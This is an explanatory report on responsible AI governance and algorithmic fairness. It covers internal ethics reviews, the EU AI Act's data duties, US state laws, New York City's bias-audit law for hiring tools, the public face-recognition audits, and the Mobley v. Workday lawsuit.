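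Work done in response to a crisis could have lasting effects. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during elections and public unrest, which grew into a broader project. In several cases reported by Rakova and colleagues, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. Many described familiar weaknesses, such as developers who test their own models for fairness and teams without the influence to stop a project. But the article also gives examples of organisations that changed how they work:

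- A health care analytics company built an ethics checklist into its release software. Teams must complete it before any model goes into use, which includes consulting stakeholders and listing foreseeable harms.
- A European telecommunications company created an award for teams that make difficult ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model because of fairness concerns.
- A Nordic energy company's performance reviews give data scientists credit for work on fairness audits.

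The organisations are all anonymous, and the article doesn't measure fairness before and after the changes. Managers also have reason to describe their own reforms favourably. Still, a checklist that blocks a release does more than state a principle, and a company that shelves a promising model gives up the benefits it expected.

Ethical objections that nobody planned for can also stop a project. A legal adviser described several pilot projects that stalled over questions about misuse, although the technology worked. Nobody had discussed at the start whether the products fitted the company's values.

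The best-documented cases come from public bodies, such as Amsterdam, which abandoned its welfare algorithm, and Essex Police, which paused its facial recognition cameras. Private companies have less reason to announce that they cancelled a product for being unfair, and a correction at the design stage may never become public. Internal reviews therefore probably succeed more often than the public record shows, and interviews with frustrated staff may also make failure look more common than it is.

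### Why the same rule works in one place and fails in another

Comparing similar rules in different organisations can show more than listing successes and failures. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 empirical studies, nine of them from Scandinavia, and identified 75 measures, including audits, training courses and ethics boards. They recorded the setting of each measure, how people responded and what followed, then looked for patterns.

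| Measure | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Clear regulation and enough capacity: better accountability and fairness | Fragmented organisation: more visible to outsiders, but no real accountability |
| Impact assessments | Design stage: better transparency and privacy | In use: staff put documentation ahead of action |
| Boards and expert reviews | Defined roles: better oversight and, in some cases, fairness | Little power or unclear enforcement: nobody had to act on the advice |
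| Staff training | Well-defined roles: staff exercised more judgement | Poor fit with local conditions: staff relied more on the AI |

Two of the successes involved expert judgement. In one employment service, quarterly checks by experts made the system fairer. The ethics board of AuroraAI, a Finnish public-service AI programme, brought together people from different disciplines and supported the use of anonymised data, but the programme set up the board too late for it to have much influence.

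Gagua and colleagues conclude that measures work when they become part of an organisation's roles and routines, while one-off exercises tend to become symbolic. Outside regulation helped but was not enough alone. They also found that technical teams often decided what an audit or assessment covered, which left out staff who knew the service and its users. Results were better when these groups shared decisions and someone followed up on what they said.

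Across all the measures, the most common unintended result was a failure of accountability (28 instances), followed by fairness problems (17). These are counts of what researchers happened to report, not failure rates. The underlying studies rarely explained why a measure had worked, so Gagua and colleagues had to infer many of the causes. Their reasoning could be circular, since it is easy to call a rule well embedded once you know it succeeded. An agency might also have both good audits and fair systems because it is competent, with the audits making little difference.

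### Signs of real authority

An outsider can still use this evidence to decide what to look for. The table separates signs that have some support from signs that are only plausible. "Some support" means interviews or case studies link the sign to action on problems. None of the studies measured whether the sign led to fairer decisions by an AI system.

| Sign | What to ask for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
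| Power to block a release | The last launch that reviewers delayed, and what changed as a result | Some support |
| Budget | Money for corrections that does not depend on the product team | Some support |
| Escalation route | A named senior person who must answer within a fixed time | Some support, but weaker |
| Recorded overrides | Each rejected recommendation, with the reason and the name of whoever rejected it | Plausible only |
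| Protection for objectors | What happened to the last few people who objected | Plausible only |

The main evidence for blocking power comes from Ahlawat and colleagues, who found that formal release processes strengthened staff in negotiations, and from the public bodies whose boards could not enforce their advice. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference, several groups proposed that employees, oversight committees, board members and outside investors should each be able to veto a system. The participants had chosen to attend and were discussing a fictional company, so their proposal doesn't show that such vetoes work in practice. Giving so many people a veto might also stop harmless products.

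At the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, responsible AI teams could work with more product teams and take on expensive tasks, such as building new datasets, when particular leaders provided money and staff. In the experiment with about 400 engineers, better data reduced bias more than anything else did, so funding for data is especially valuable.

Most of the evidence for escalation routes comes from organisations that lack them, such as the company with more than 50 business units. One exception is a financial services company, which told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that after it named an ethics lead for each project, concerns surfaced earlier and became part of formal decisions. This fits the older research on workplace programmes, in which making somebody responsible for diversity worked better than most alternatives.

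Protecting people who object would plausibly help, because many interviewees were afraid and some people who notice bias keep quiet. But none of these studies compared companies that protect objectors with companies that do not. A written promise would be weak evidence that a company protects objectors. Better evidence would be whether the last three people who tried to delay a launch still work there, and whether the company has promoted any of them.

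Recording overrides would make the other signs easier to check. Suppose a responsible AI team makes 40 recommendations in a year and product managers accept 38. That acceptance rate would overstate the team's influence if the two rejected recommendations were the only ones that would have delayed a launch. A log of who rejected each recommendation and why would show this, and would also identify who should answer for the decision if the system later harmed someone.

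Such a log can mislead too. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff sometimes narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse. A weak team might therefore have no overrides on record because it had stopped asking for anything difficult. An investigator would need to ask the staff, in confidence, what they had left out.

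## What legal duties and outside audits add

Companies rarely let outsiders see logs of rejected recommendations or the test results behind them. But legislators can require companies to test for bias and publish the results, judges can order them to hand over records, and researchers can sometimes test a product without the company's permission. The influence of lawyers at the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied suggests that outside pressure can also strengthen the position of staff.

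### What there is to comply with

Laws that require diversity policies for AI are rare, though one would expect to find them if the policies mainly documented compliance. Legislators have written rules about examining data, publishing audits and notifying applicants, but none of the rules below requires a developer to employ a diverse team or adopt a diversity policy.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
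|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Examine data for bias and act on what turns up |
| EU AI Act, Article 95 | Voluntary | Codes of conduct, which may include diverse development teams |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since 1 January 2026 | No discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, and notice that AI is in use |
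| Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Transparency and rights for consumers |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | A yearly bias audit, a public summary and notice to candidates |

Most companies with a diversity policy for AI must therefore have other reasons for it, such as winning clients or reassuring investors and staff. The EU's duties on biased data still do not apply to anyone, and they did not apply in late 2024, when Malik and colleagues' respondents worried that governance structures might exist only for regulatory compliance.

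### The European Union's rules on data

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of these systems to examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for. Developers must also consider their assumptions about what the data measure. Doing this carefully might have exposed the flaw in the American hospital algorithm.

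Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap. Official technical standards are meant to supply more detail, and a developer who follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. For now, a developer preparing for Article 10 has to decide for itself how to measure bias.

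Diverse teams appear only in the voluntary part of the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, EU and national authorities should facilitate codes of conduct that may cover "inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of stakeholders. A recital, or explanatory passage, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds gender balance. Making the data duties compulsory and team diversity voluntary is defensible on the present evidence. In the experiment with about 400 engineers, better data clearly reduced bias, while the engineers' sex made no detectable difference.

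The data duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring software. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties apply to stand-alone systems already on the market by the new date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could start selling a CV-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 and stay outside Article 10 as long as it made only minor changes. Most vendors update their models often, so how many tools stay exempt will depend largely on how regulators interpret "substantially".

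The same amendment made it easier to test for bias lawfully. *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exception for using sensitive data to detect bias, which previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, to developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A bank, for example, now has less reason to claim that European law prevents it from holding the data it needs to check its loan model for ethnic bias.

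But the new provision does not require the bank to check. It also bars other parties from accessing the data, and a literal reading of that ban could exclude an external auditor.

### American states and the federal government

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that Illinois employers must now give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way. Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, make testing of hiring software relevant evidence in a discrimination case, though they do not require employers to test. The quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results are also relevant, so an employer that found a gap and did nothing about it would gain little by producing the results in court.

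Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by imposing a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

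Colorado's new law replaces requirements for companies' internal governance with consumer rights, such as the right to an explanation of a decision that AI influenced. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it also stops developers and users of AI from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. An explanation can help a rejected borrower contest a mistake in her own case, but somebody would have to compare many decisions to discover that the model rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men.

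State officials were still revising the detailed rules in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Unequal results are often unintentional, so a company that never looked for them would face little risk of state enforcement during that period.

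The federal government now opposes much of this work. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact. Under this legal theory, an unjustified unequal effect can be discrimination even without intent. His July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers. The order applies to federal purchases and does not ban tests for bias. A vendor might still hesitate to adjust how a model treats different groups if it feared losing a government contract.

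A further order in December 2025 criticised Colorado's law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), another federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it. American companies now face conflicting pressures, and a prominent diversity policy may reassure regulators less than it did a few years ago.

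### An audit that no hiring tool can fail

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented test of compulsory bias audits. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

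The audit has to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. Employers don't have to reach any particular ratio, so a tool that selects women at a third of men's rate satisfies the law as long as the employer publishes the figure. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency enforces them.

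If a tool gives candidates scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a gap further up the scale. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

Employers also decide whether the law covers them, because it applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other single factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% would need an audit, but one that gives the same software 40% and the interview 45% would not. The second employer's applicants have no way of telling the two cases apart.

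### Why missing audits do not prove violations

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required audit reports and notices to candidates as a job applicant might. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

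These findings do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. An employer might still be waiting for an auditor, or might email its notices to applicants, and the students did not apply. Some employers may never have heard of the law, and some may have hidden the report or decided not to publish it. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

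When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. That is a real change in behaviour, but it does not show whether the replacement method is fairer.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first months. Later searches found more audits, but by November 2024 another team had found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

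Some evidence suggests that employers hold back unfavourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search for reports began.

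Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. Companies therefore have reason to avoid producing evidence against themselves, much as in Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance. The published audits are probably more favourable than audits of all the tools in use would be.

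### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger protection against biased hiring tools, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

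In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that only nine ratios in 386 were that low. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them.

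An employer's audit may also contain little or no information about that employer. The law allows auditors to pool records from several companies that use the same tool, and to use "test data" when there are too few real records. Three quarters of the reports used real records. Among the others, one audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores should favour no group, whatever the tool does, so a good result from such a test is no evidence that the tool is fair.

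Some companies nevertheless advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor's record is similar in that it awarded "passes" to tools for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These audits seem to have served as compliance documents. They may have reassured clients and candidates, but they gave readers little reason to believe that the tools were fair.

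The law requires a new audit each year, but the researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Without recent data or the tool's version number, a reader can't tell whether the tool has become fairer.

### Applicants who do not state their sex or race

Many applicants leave the demographic questions blank, and the audit then leaves them out of its ratios. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for at least some people. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are missing, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

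**selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)**

In the earlier example, the employer's software selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The employer could also have 20 more applicants who did not state their sex.

| Who the 20 were | Women's rate | Men's rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the audit leaves them out | 40/100 = 40% | 50/100 = 50% | 0.80 |
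| 20 women, none selected | 40/120 = 33% | 50/100 = 50% | 0.67 |
| 20 women, all selected | 60/120 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | 1.00 |
| 10 women, none selected, and 10 men, all selected | 40/110 = 36% | 60/110 = 55% | 0.67 |

The true ratio behind the published 0.8 could therefore be clearly below the four-fifths guideline or show perfect equality. If 50 applicants were missing instead of 20, women could even have the higher selection rate, at 90 out of 150, or 60%.

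Seventy percent of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could make this calculation might have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all the missing people belong to whichever group is being examined. If they had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Both figures show how many of the reported ratios are inconclusive, and neither estimates how many tools discriminate.

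Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish these limits, along with selection rates for people who did not disclose their details. Those rates would still leave the result uncertain. If readers knew that the software had selected 9 of the 20 applicants who did not disclose, the women's ratio could still be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00, depending on which nine it selected. It would be better to persuade more applicants to disclose their details, for example by hiding those details from recruiters.

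### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These were unproven, and one company could have several. Still, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

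The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce this law because candidates often do not know that software scored them. Even those who wanted to complain might not have got through, since 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached the department.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to redirect complaints, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Repeating the test calls and reviewing the same 32 companies would be a simple way to check those promises. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the department's promises nor this law sets a minimum impact ratio.

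In August, City & State New York (2026) reported on a separate review by the Comptroller of the AI that city agencies use. The review found a similar weakness in that some risk assessments were voluntary and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would probably produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but not necessarily fairer hiring. The law allows means-end decoupling, because an employer can obey every part of it without changing a single hiring decision. No study has measured whether the law made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could with so few published audits.

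### Face software that improved after outside tests

In another case, clear improvement followed outside measurement. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted the pictures by skin tone, and published the error rates with the companies named. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

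| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months of learning their results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos still had error rates for this group close to those the three companies had a year earlier.

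This makes it likely that public naming helped, but the comparison is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. The three named companies might also have released better versions without being named. Because they knew which kinds of photograph the researchers had used, they could have improved on those without improving as much on other kinds. A stronger study would have tested all five companies at the start and named some of them at random.

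Even with those doubts, the sequel was far more encouraging than New York's. Several things differed at once.

| | Local Law 144 | The face software audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | An auditor hired by the company | Researchers with no contract |
| What they tested | An employer's use of a supplier's tool | The supplier's own product |
| Data | Different for each audit, sometimes pooled or invented | The same photographs for every company |
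| Where the results appeared | Scattered across company websites | Side by side, with names |
| Follow-up | Yearly in principle, often missing | The same test a year later |

The second row may matter most, because Microsoft could retrain its own model, whereas an employer that rents a CV-ranking tool can only complain to the supplier, change the cut-off score or stop using the tool. Side-by-side results also gave buyers a reason to prefer one product to another, but a job applicant who finds a ratio of 0.85 on one employer's website has nothing to compare it with.

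Researchers cannot simply test hiring software the same way. Any paying customer with a set of photographs could test the face products, but hiring software vendors do not usually let outsiders submit a thousand CVs and see the scores. A law could give qualified researchers that access. Gerchick and colleagues suggest other changes, including a public register, a rule that employers must file an audit before they use a tool, and a statement of who reviewed the results and how the company acts on them. That statement would connect the audit to a named person, which Local Law 144 does not do.

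The face audits also measured only one narrow task. Software that recognises darker-skinned women more accurately is fairer by that metric, but police or employers can still use it in ways that harm these women. As with the hospital algorithm, outsiders with a well-chosen test prompted the correction. We can learn little from either case about the companies' diversity policies, except that any they had did not prevent the problem.

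### Mobley v. Workday

Courts may hold a company responsible regardless of its policies. One closely watched American case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, alleges that the software repeatedly and unlawfully screened him out of jobs. He and the other plaintiffs claim that it disadvantages people because of age, race and disability. Workday contests the claims, and no court has decided whether they are true.

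On 16 May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining. Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintended unequal effects. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree with that reading, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim.

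The judge's order of 6 March mattered less than some commentators suggested. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". When a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law, so a claim that survives this stage still has to be proved.

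In June 2026 the judge ruled on a revised complaint. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from a firm that defends employers, reports that claims under California's employment law can proceed even for people who live and applied for jobs outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the software from its headquarters there. A disability claim, which alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as employment gaps, also survived. The judge threw out a new claim about Asian American applicants, along with allegations about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

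In the June ruling, the judge also rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California law if the employers using its software were not. The judge held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination when it carries out hiring tasks on the employer's behalf. An earlier ruling had accepted a similar theory under federal law, with the EEOC's support. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the court wanted to avoid loopholes. Without such liability, an employer might blame the software, while the supplier replied that it had never hired or rejected anyone.

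If this reasoning holds, a supplier could not avoid liability through a policy that makes customers responsible for fairness, like those of the "ethics allocators" in Chi and colleagues' study. Employers could still be liable too, since suing the supplier does not excuse the customer. A diversity policy might still influence a judge, since research shows that American judges increasingly accepted diversity programmes as evidence of compliance. But the plaintiffs' case depends on how the software treated applicants, which a policy cannot show without test results.

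A lawsuit can also bring out evidence that audits miss. The collective action alleges age discrimination, which Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine. An employer in New York could therefore have published a perfect audit of its screening software every year without releasing any figures on age. In court, each side can demand the other's records and question witnesses under oath.

A lawsuit is a slow way to find out whether a system is fair. Mobley sued in 2023, and after more than three years the parties are still arguing mostly about which claims may go forward. They could settle before anyone publishes the software's selection rates by age.
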